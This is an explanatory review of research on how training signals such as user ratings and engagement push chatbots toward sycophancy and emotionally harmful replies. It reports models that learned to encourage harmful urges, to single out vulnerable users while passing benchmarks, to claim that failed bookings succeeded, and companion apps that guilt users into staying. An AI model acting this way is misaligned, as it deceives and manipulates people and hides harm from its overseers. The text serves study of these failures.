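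The joy signal performed best overall, but it would be a poor reward for some conversations. The nursing student is unlikely to answer joyfully after any decent reply to her news, so a model rewarded for joy might learn to change the subject. Pang and colleagues likewise warn that reducing controversy could prevent people from discussing serious matters or the bad things that happen to them. The researchers did not measure flattery, which can also draw happy answers.

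Long messages from users can also be a sign of distress. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that, in simulated dialogues, rewarding only the length of users' messages raised every measure of distress and led users to ruminate, or go over the same painful thoughts repeatedly. Rewarding signs of therapeutic progress gave users more insight but also more negative feelings, and barely changed how likely they were to return. Optimising directly for predicted retention improved retention only a little. A weighted combination of many signals raised retention more than twice as much and avoided the failures seen with single signals. These results depend on how realistically the simulated users behave, but they fit Chai's finding that optimising the obvious engagement signal isn't always the best way to keep users.

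### Harm aimed at a few users

People may give a thumbs up to replies that harm them. This could make ratings a risky reward, although they look safer than behaviour because a user who feels insulted can give a thumbs down. Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns from such approval. They used simulated users because an experiment on real ones would be costly and might be unethical.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users, who marked some replies as especially good or bad. An algorithm then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. This method needs only a mark on each reply, whereas ordinary preference tuning requires comparing two versions.

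In the therapy setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone, and said how strongly they wanted to act on it. Another copy of Llama played the user and gave positive feedback when the reply supported the urge. Within a few rounds, the model went from giving proper advice to encouraging users to act on their urges, and it sometimes told them how. Williams and colleagues call this extreme sycophancy. It is also emotionally harmful here, since it could encourage someone in crisis to hurt themselves.

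The researchers partly built in that result by setting up users who rewarded encouragement. The model's quick learning was less predictable, because it could find the rewarded replies only through random variation in its own output, and its safety training discouraged them.

The researchers then made only some users vulnerable, giving them background descriptions which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and gave more sensible feedback. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising everyone else properly. It also did this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

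The reward-gap formula applies to each message separately, so the other 98% of users protect the vulnerable ones only if the model can't tell the two groups apart. The background descriptions made the groups easy to distinguish. Real messages contain weaker clues, and real people are less consistent than these simulated ones, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of how small a group a commercial model would learn to exploit.

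Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change, because the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users in training were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. A benchmark without messages from people like these users will not trigger the behaviour, so a good sycophancy score is weak evidence that the model treats them well.

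The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's benchmark scores. The safety examples presumably taught the model how to answer messages like those in the examples, while user feedback kept rewarding encouragement in the therapy conversations.

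The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o mini, read each conversation and remove it from the training data if the chatbot's behaviour looked harmful. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the removed replies as examples to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on borderline conversations that passed the filter. The more encouraging replies in these conversations probably still got more approval, so training kept pushing the model toward encouragement.

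In a second setting, where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, the filter missed the subtler problems. Without a filter, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Training with a filter instead taught it to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This example involves deception rather than emotional harm, but a filter for replies that encourage dependence could fail in the same way. It might catch "you don't need anyone else" but miss a series of small discouraging remarks about the user's friends.

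The team found similar behaviour in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. However, most of the conversations had only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not make the harm noticeably worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by the company's count. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the reward as one of several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and newer data.

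OpenAI reported that, besides flattering people, its updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company calls all of this sycophancy, but reinforcing someone's despair can harm them even if the reply contains no flattery.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. A simple calculation shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum,

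$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{main}} + w_2\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

and that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery loses by 0.7 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.2. The main reward still penalises flattery exactly as before, but the total now favours it. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.

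Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet added its research on mirroring and emotional reliance to the release process. The company chose to launch because users had responded well.

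That trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-ups, a trial that counts them will tend to show an improvement whether or not the replies are good for people.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

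OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models before release, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That might reduce advice that users come to regret. It is less likely to reduce dependence, since users can be very satisfied with a model they are attached to, and many later resisted GPT-4o's retirement.

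This is the clearest public case of user feedback entering a major model's reward shortly before its replies got worse, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, saying that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that several changes may have contributed. The company did not report the obvious test, retraining the model without the thumbs reward. The update was live for only a few days, so it probably accounts for little of the behaviour in the GPT-4o conversations that Moore and colleagues collected.

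### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps have a more direct interest in keeping people talking, since many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a technical report, describes a language model optimised for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that engagement grew strongly over nine months after launch, and that cases where the model broke its instructions fell by 78%. Some faults, including needless refusals, a preachy tone and too many emoji, got worse before later versions corrected them. These faults would quickly irritate users, whereas users' growing dependence might never show up as a fault in engagement data.

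The moment when a user says goodbye is a good place to look for the effects of such a goal. For De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations with six companion apps. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the chatbot's reply. (The abstract calls these "real farewells", but the apps were real and the users were not.)

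On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and operates as a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used a manipulative tactic. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The second most common was to imply that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

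The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people saw one of the same replies, or a plainer neutral one, in an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages, on average | Intention to stop using the app |
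|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye did. The researchers traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger and found no sign that enjoyment explained them. In a sample of 250 conversations where people wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A model rewarded for getting another message would be rewarded for all 250.

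The size of that advantage matters if a developer trains on it. Suppose each further message earned one point of reward and a model used the "one more thing" hook in 5% of farewells. By the reward-gap formula, tuning at $\beta = 1$ would raise the hook's use to about 60% of farewells.

Rewarding a slower signal, such as long-term retention, might penalise the needy and coercive replies, because they made people much more inclined to quit. It would not discourage the hook, which prolonged conversations most without making people any more likely to want to quit. De Freitas and colleagues warn that this combination makes such subtle tactics tempting to companies.

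A user can be slow to leave a chat without being dependent on the chatbot, though. "I exist solely for you" comes close to encouraging dependence, because it makes the user feel responsible for the chatbot. "One more thing" is a crude way to delay a goodbye, but people also say it to each other. The experiments followed people for at most ten minutes after they said goodbye, and the researchers leave open whether repeated exposure does psychological harm.

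The researchers also do not know why the apps behave this way. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said that a company that makes money from engagement would be tempted to exploit the moment when a user says goodbye. That describes a motive, but the paper lists optimisation of the model, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes.

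The differences between the apps don't establish whether training for engagement leads to harmful replies. Flourish had none, which fits the idea that commercial goals matter, but it is one app, and its model, prompts and purpose may all differ from the others'. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five, even though it had published its method of selecting replies for engagement two years earlier. This is evidence against a simple link between engagement training and harmful replies, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because Chai's system may have changed since then.

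Imitation could also explain some of the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters, which may be written to be possessive or dramatic. A character who grabs someone by the arm and says "you're not going" resembles one in a romance novel, and a model could have learned that scene in pretraining. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same character prompts to copies of an app's model from before and after engagement training, then compare how they respond when someone says goodbye.

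## Which training stage contributes most?

Each stage of training can reward bad replies, but that doesn't tell us how much each one contributes. Researchers usually blame preference tuning for sycophancy. Sharma et al. and Shapira et al. traced the bias to preference comparisons and reward models, and OpenAI suspected its thumbs-up reward. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that most papers repeating this explanation never tested the same models before preference tuning.

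Some early evidence pointed the other way. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Other researchers later reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

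Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders can't check what it was like earlier. A few also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test and see when emotionally harmful replies appear.

### The same tests after every stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* does this with three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The models' developers published both the checkpoints and the training data, except for the pretraining text of Llama 3.1, the Meta base model that Tülu 3 starts from. The paper uses three benchmarks, each covering a different kind of sycophancy.

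SycEval measures whether a model abandons correct answers when challenged. It starts with 500 maths and 500 medical questions. When the model gets one right, another model generates a wrong answer and four rebuttals supporting it, ranging from a plain contradiction to one that cites a paper that doesn't exist. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

In the Perez opinion test, a user describes their background and views, then asks a disputed question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.

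ELEPHANT, from Myra Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy and is the closest of the three to emotional harm. It includes 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers decided the poster was in the wrong, and 3,777 statements that rest on a questionable assumption. GPT-4o marks each reply to the first two sets for validation (whether it emotionally validates the user), indirectness (whether it avoids giving direct guidance) and framing (whether it accepts the user's premise). It marks replies to the statements for framing only. The benchmark also includes human-written replies, which GPT-4o marks the same way.

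The table gives an average of four of these ELEPHANT measures, in per cent. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models had another round of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers. SmolLM3's developers made their final model by merging two checkpoints.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
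| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference tuning. Across three models and three benchmarks, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned checkpoint in all nine cases. Preference tuning raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, one on each benchmark, so the effect may depend on the training recipe.

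### What SFT changed in personal advice

The separate ELEPHANT measures show that SFT had mixed effects. On ordinary requests for advice, the base models validated the user's feelings in 22% to 30% of replies, compared with 65% to 84% for the SFT checkpoints and only 19% for people. Some of the rise after SFT is sycophancy, but some is probably a gain in empathy, because ELEPHANT counts comfort as validation and would give a good score to a model that never comforted anyone.

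The Reddit posts are a better test, because readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. People validated these posters 6.7% of the time. After SFT, SmolLM3 did so 61% of the time, OLMo 3 74% and Tülu 3 56%. Preference tuning then raised OLMo 3's rate to 88% but lowered SmolLM3's to 52% and Tülu 3's to 51%. Even here, the validation rate doesn't show whether a reply was comforting the poster or approving of what they did.

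Models start accepting the user's premise earlier, in pretraining. Base models already accepted it in 80% to 86% of their replies to requests for advice, compared with 63% for people, and later training changed this much less than it changed validation. Base models are trained to continue text, and a continuation normally keeps the text's assumptions.

The four-measure average also leaves out some of the larger effects of preference tuning. On the Reddit posts, preference tuning made indirect replies more common by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 in Tülu 3. It also made OLMo 3 less likely to accept the poster's framing, by 17 points. Averaging all seven measures would turn Tülu 3's small fall into a rise of about 1.5 points. So preference tuning had a larger effect than the table shows on how these models treat people who have behaved badly, though not in a consistent direction.

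### Why a small increase can hide a strong push

The 92% figure measures how high the score already was after SFT, not how strongly preference tuning affected it. On the opinion test, a model with no bias would score 50%, which is 54% of Tülu 3's score of 92.0% after preference tuning.

The tuning formula gives a fairer way to compare stages. Suppose that every sycophantic reply earns $\Delta$ more reward than every other reply, and that the starting model is sycophantic with probability $p$. After tuning at strength $\beta$, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

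$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\Delta$$

So the same reward gap adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting rate. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the rate by 23 percentage points in a model that starts at 50%, but by only 9 in one that starts at 84%.

An early training stage can set the rate of harmful replies that a later stage amplifies. If SFT leaves that rate near its maximum, even a strongly biased reward will seem to have little effect.

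The next table applies this to the opinion scores. The log-odds are rough calculations from the published averages, assuming that SFT and reinforcement learning also add a fixed amount.

| Stage | Tülu 3: points | Tülu 3: log-odds | OLMo 3: points | OLMo 3: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +12.7 | +0.77 | +8.0 | +0.44 |
| Preference tuning | +7.2 | +0.72 | +2.2 | +0.14 |
| Final reinforcement learning | +1.5 | +0.22 | +11.7 | +1.16 |

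SFT contributed many more percentage points to Tülu 3's sycophancy score than preference tuning did, but the two stages had about equal effects when measured in log-odds. SFT's 92% share of the score therefore doesn't mean that it was 92% of the cause. This doesn't support the usual explanation in general, since preference tuning left SmolLM3 unchanged on the same test and often lowered scores on the others.

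In the last row, OLMo 3's largest rise came in its final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It sided with users on political questions 93.0% of the time after this stage, up from 75.2%. The researchers don't explain why. This stage comes after preference tuning, so neither SFT nor preference tuning accounts for the rise on its own. The same kind of stage barely affected Tülu 3, so it doesn't always have this effect.

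### Which training data looks sycophantic?

The team also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They built a sycophancy direction for each model much as one builds a persona vector, using 450 opinion questions with one answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't. They then ran training examples through the model and gave each example $x$ the score

$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu) \cdot \hat{v}$$

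where $\bar{a}(x)$ is the model's average activation over the example, $\mu$ is the average for all the scored training data, and $\hat{v}$ is the sycophancy direction. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than an average piece of training data does.

By this measure, SFT data and preference data were about equally sycophantic per example in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But counting repeated passes, SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. Each model's four highest-scoring datasets also came from SFT. The researchers conclude that exposure to sycophancy is probably greatest during SFT.

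There is reason to doubt the ranking. OLMo 3's top datasets consist mainly of maths and programming exercises, and SmolLM3's include collections of summaries and rewritten text. In a typical example from OLMo 3's top dataset, the user asks how much weight a farmer's cattle have gained, and the reply starts to calculate it without flattering anyone. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect those.

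Two of their own checks add to the doubt. In one, they added the direction to each model's activations and scored how sycophantic its replies were, from 0 to 100. SmolLM3's score rose from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42, but OLMo 3's rose only from 27 to 28. In the other, they scored Tülu 3's datasets with a direction taken from the base model, and the resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the earlier one.

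The amount of data in a training stage is also a poor guide to its influence. An SFT example about cattle mainly teaches the model to do arithmetic. A preference pair teaches it whatever distinguishes the better reply from the worse one, so a modest number of pairs can have a large effect if that distinction is the same in all of them. In all three models, the preferred replies scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. The difference was small, but preference tuning acts on such differences.

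### Deferring to a claim and giving way in conversation

Yao and colleagues argue that the dispute persists partly because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, as when a user writes "I think the answer is B" alongside a question. The other is backing down when the user objects to the model's answer. The nursing student could run into both, because her first message contains her theory about the examiner and she may well object if the model questions it.

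The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, a lineage being a base model and the models trained from it. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and read the model's probabilities for the answer letters directly. This let them separate how far a claim moved the model from how firmly the model had held its answer. If $\hat{a}$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the one the user suggests, the lead of the first over the second is

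$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x)$$

before the suggestion. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. For the model to switch to $x$, the push has to be at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 30%, a log-odds lead of 0.7. If a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 1 towards Sydney, the model will answer Sydney. A tuned model might give Canberra 98% and Sydney 1%, a lead of about 4.6, so a shift of 3 leaves its answer unchanged. Someone who counted only changed answers would call the tuned model less sycophantic, even though the user's claim moved it three times as far.

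In the experiments, post-training (everything after pretraining) multiplied the models' leads by a factor of two to twenty. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when the claim came with the question, although the claims moved them at least as much in most lineages.

Every base model already deferred to claims, and some sources moved it more than others. For example, a professor's statement had more effect than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Post-training preserved the direction of 196 out of 200 such comparisons, ten for each lineage on each dataset. Part of the effect isn't deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

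The results for giving way in conversation were quite different. After the model answered correctly, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. The base models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and still dropped between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

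This behaviour was already present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint gave way most, and preference tuning reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, giving way increased at every stage. The effect of preference tuning was also mixed on the three benchmarks.

Post-trained models abandoned correct answers more often when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", these models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the original question. In several models, how firmly the model held its answer made little difference to whether it switched. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most firmly held answers, but Qwen2.5's released version gave up only about a quarter, so tuning a model for conversation doesn't have to make it this compliant.

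The claim that base models keep their answers is based on only three models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter after the user's reply. One of the three, Llama 3.1, switched answers about half the time when the user named an alternative. The test also used exam questions with short answers, and a model might change its position more or less easily after writing three paragraphs about a family quarrel.

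### How much models yield, and on which questions

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) studies 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining. Its questions are closer to personal advice. In one, a narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable.

The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves and ran every story with both verdicts. The user then disagreed, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark. The amount of yielding to an opposing opinion is

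$$S_{\mathrm{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[\mathrm{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \mathrm{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\right]$$

where $r$ is the first verdict and $\mathrm{flip}$ is the probability that the model's second verdict differs from it. The subtraction is important, because weak models change their answers for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 reversed 46% of verdicts after a neutral remark, which is little better than tossing a coin.

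In most lineages, models yielded before post-training, but the behavior appeared at different times. K2-Horizon already yielded at its first public checkpoint. In OLMo 3, $S_{\mathrm{op}}$ jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected data, when the developers introduced text containing instructions and answers. Apertus yielded little until SFT, which raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27. From base to final model, the score typically rose or fell by about 0.11.

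The OLMo 3 result doesn't clearly separate the training stages. The "base" model had already learned from examples of instructions, so finding a behaviour there doesn't prove that the model learned it from ordinary human writing. The three-benchmark study also found, surprisingly, that SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions most often after mid-training (96%).

Huang and Cai also asked which questions a model yields on, and here later training mattered much more. The base model's behavior under pressure barely predicted which stories would sway the final model, but the behavior of the checkpoint after preference tuning predicted them very well. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using that checkpoint as a predictor removed 85% of the prediction error left after accounting for how the model behaves without pressure. Using a differently tuned model from the same base removed only 19%.

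The peanut story shows how large these differences can be. Meta's own assistant and another, Hermes 3, both come from Llama 3.1. An opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict from 12% to 94%, compared with 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

If the same is true of personal conversations, two models with equal average scores could fail different people. Pretraining might leave a model inclined to yield, while SFT and preference tuning determine whether it yields to the student about her examiner or to someone else about their diet. A developer looking for the risky cases would learn more from the model's own previous checkpoint than from a related model. In a test on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the previous checkpoint's list of the most pressure-sensitive stories was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a related model's list.

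Evidence from inside the models also fits an early origin, but it is indirect. Huang and Cai cite *Tracing Persona Vectors through LLM Pretraining*, in which Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tracked directions for sycophancy and other traits through the pretraining of OLMo 3 and Apertus. The directions formed early, and adding them to the post-trained models' activations still changed their behaviour. But a model needs some representation of flattery just to predict what flatterers write. Apertus had one early in pretraining but hardly yielded until SFT, so having one isn't enough to make a model yield much.

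### Why the studies disagree

Base models are hard to test because the choice of prompt can decide the result. In another ELEPHANT test, models had to say in one word whether a Reddit poster was at fault, and Reddit had judged every poster to be at fault. OLMo 3's base model judged 99.7% of them not at fault, while SmolLM3's did so for 0.2%. Neither figure measures sycophancy, since each model was just repeating one label. On the open-ended ELEPHANT questions, only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent and on topic, so their scores in the first table describe a minority of what they wrote.

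In SycEval, base models abandoned correct answers on 59% to 78% of challenges, more than their SFT versions did, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. But half of the challenges put the wrong claim before the question, so they test deference to the prompt. In the other half, the text given to base models ends with the label "Revised Answer:". Because base models continue text, this label could prompt them to give a different answer. The later checkpoints use a chat format without that label.

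The source of the first answer also matters. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had chosen, whereas Huang and Cai challenged verdicts they had written themselves. A base model may give up a verdict more easily if it was unlikely to produce that verdict itself. This could explain why, before post-training, Yao and colleagues found little yielding to a bare challenge and Huang and Cai found a good deal.

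The term "preference tuning" also covers different methods. Flattery is usually explained by people rewarding replies that please them. But the names of OLMo 3's preference datasets, such as "llm_judged" and "delta_learning", suggest that models supplied many of the comparisons. One of SmolLM3's datasets seems to pair replies from a large Qwen model with replies from a very small one. Training on such pairs would teach a model to write like a better model, which could plausibly have little effect on flattery. The results are therefore evidence about preference tuning in these three recipes, but much weaker evidence about how human approval affects a model.

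Human preferences could also have had an effect earlier, through the SFT data, because much of it was written by other models that had usually been through preference tuning themselves. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it can't measure this influence. As a first check, it scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies for sycophancy. All of them scored lower than the SFT data, but their style also differs. In a fairer comparison within each pair, the reply that Reddit users preferred was the more sycophantic one only 52% to 53% of the time.

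For these open models, there is a good case for intervening before preference tuning. SFT produced most of the rise in social sycophancy, and by the end of SFT, models already backed down when a user objected without giving a reason. The evidence blaming preference tuning is weaker than many papers imply, but none of these studies trained the same model with and without each stage, which would be necessary to measure how much each stage contributes.

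### Is the answer the same for other kinds of harm?

All of these results are about sycophancy, mostly in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. We can't tell from them which stage makes a model cruel, cold or possessive, and we have no reason to expect the same stage to contribute most to every harmful behavior. SFT taught these models to validate people far more often, so the stage that contributed most to sycophancy may also have reduced coldness the most.

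In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) examined replies in which the model itself seems distressed. They gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. By the end of eight rounds, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often wrote that it was failing, giving up or breaking down. More than 70% of its eight-round conversations reached at least 5 on a ten-point frustration scale, as judged by another model, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

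To find out which training stage produces this distress, the researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They cut off 20 of Gemma's distressed replies partway and reworded them to sound less like Gemma. Each model then continued each opening 50 times. The three base models behaved fairly similarly, but post-training made Gemma express more distress and the other two less. When the opening was still neutral, high frustration appeared in 2% of continuations from Gemma's base model, 6% from its post-trained version, and none from the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models.

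So the same broad stage made one family worse and two families better. Similarly, preference tuning raised OLMo 3's sycophancy scores and mostly lowered SmolLM3's. It may be more useful to ask what a particular developer did in a stage than which stage is responsible.

A chatbot that expresses distress doesn't necessarily distress the user. Some people might find such a reply funny, but a lonely person could find it frightening or feel responsible for the chatbot, much as some companion apps make people feel when they say goodbye. Soligo and colleagues did not test how people react. They also had no checkpoints from the middle of Gemma's post-training, so they can't say whether SFT, preference tuning or later reinforcement learning caused the change. OLMo's developers publish such checkpoints, and the researchers suggest using them to find out what keeps that model calm.

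## How well does training against harmful replies work?

Preference tuning raised OLMo 3's score for social sycophancy and lowered SmolLM3's, so its effect depends largely on which replies a developer rewards. Reducing emotionally harmful replies requires a training signal that separates them from good ones and a judge who can tell whether the trained model has improved. Researchers have tried using emotion labels and counsellors' answers as the signal, while OpenAI has used guidelines it checked with clinicians.

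### Preference pairs built from opposite emotions

The DPO loss follows from the tuning formula, in which the tuned model's probability for a reply is $\pi_0 e^{\beta r}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \log Z\right]$$

Two replies to the same message share the same $Z$, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$:

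$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model.

In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) built such pairs without asking anyone to compare replies. They used EmpatheticDialogues, in which every conversation has an emotion label. The preferred reply was the one the human listener gave. The rejected reply came from a conversation labelled with the opposite emotion on Plutchik's wheel, a diagram that arranges emotions in opposing pairs. For the nursing student, the preferred reply might be "I'm so sorry, that must be crushing", and the rejected one "Congratulations, you must be so proud!"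 The researchers fine-tuned Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on the conversations and then applied DPO.

The rejected replies differ from the preferred ones in subject as well as mood, so the model could reduce its loss partly by staying on topic. The model also learns nothing about sycophancy or dependence from these pairs. For example, a reply that sides with the student against her examiner suits her mood at least as well as a candid one.

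A classifier scored model and human replies for emotional reactions, interpretations of the speaker's feelings, and attempts to explore those feelings. The average distance between the model's scores and those of the human replies fell from 0.773 after fine-tuning to 0.701 after DPO. All of that improvement came from emotional reactions, where the distance fell from 0.945 to 0.588. On the other two features, the distance increased slightly.

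People with an education in psychology or social work also rated 135 examples, and they overwhelmingly preferred the original Zephyr to the version trained with DPO. The original's replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 63 for the DPO model, and people tend to favour longer answers. When the researchers made the original model write short replies, the DPO model did as well or better on most of the rated qualities.

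Raters scored the dataset's human replies lower than the models' replies, even though DPO had used the human replies as the preferred examples. In 2018, EmpatheticDialogues greatly improved models trained on Reddit, but a chat model from 2023 or 2024 probably had less to learn from crowd-workers' short answers.

### Reinforcement learning with an empathy reward

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Empathy-R1* to improve answers to long posts from people seeking help. They collected 40,959 questions and 168,470 answers from Chinese counselling platforms and forums. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 200 examples with an analysis before each answer. The analysis covers the person's emotions, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from the exchange, and how to respond. Another model wrote these analyses, and a psychology professional reviewed them.

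In the second stage, the model wrote four attempts at each answer. An attempt earned one point for following the format and another if

$$\cos\bigl(E(q), E(a)\bigr) > T$$

where $E$ turns the question $q$ or the answer $a$ into a list of numbers, the cosine measures how similar the two lists are, and $T$ is a threshold. The researchers had trained $E$ to place a question close to a professional counsellor's answer, and far from answers with the wrong emotion, stock phrases and answers to other questions.

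The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If three attempts earn 2 points and one earns 1, the three get an advantage of about 0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Training then makes the three more likely and the fourth much less likely. If all four earn the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

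Nobody reads the answers at this stage. The similarity score can penalise generic comfort, a common form of unempathetic reply, but it can't detect whether the model has accepted a one-sided story. An answer that repeated the student's grievance in sympathetic words might score well because it closely resembled her message.

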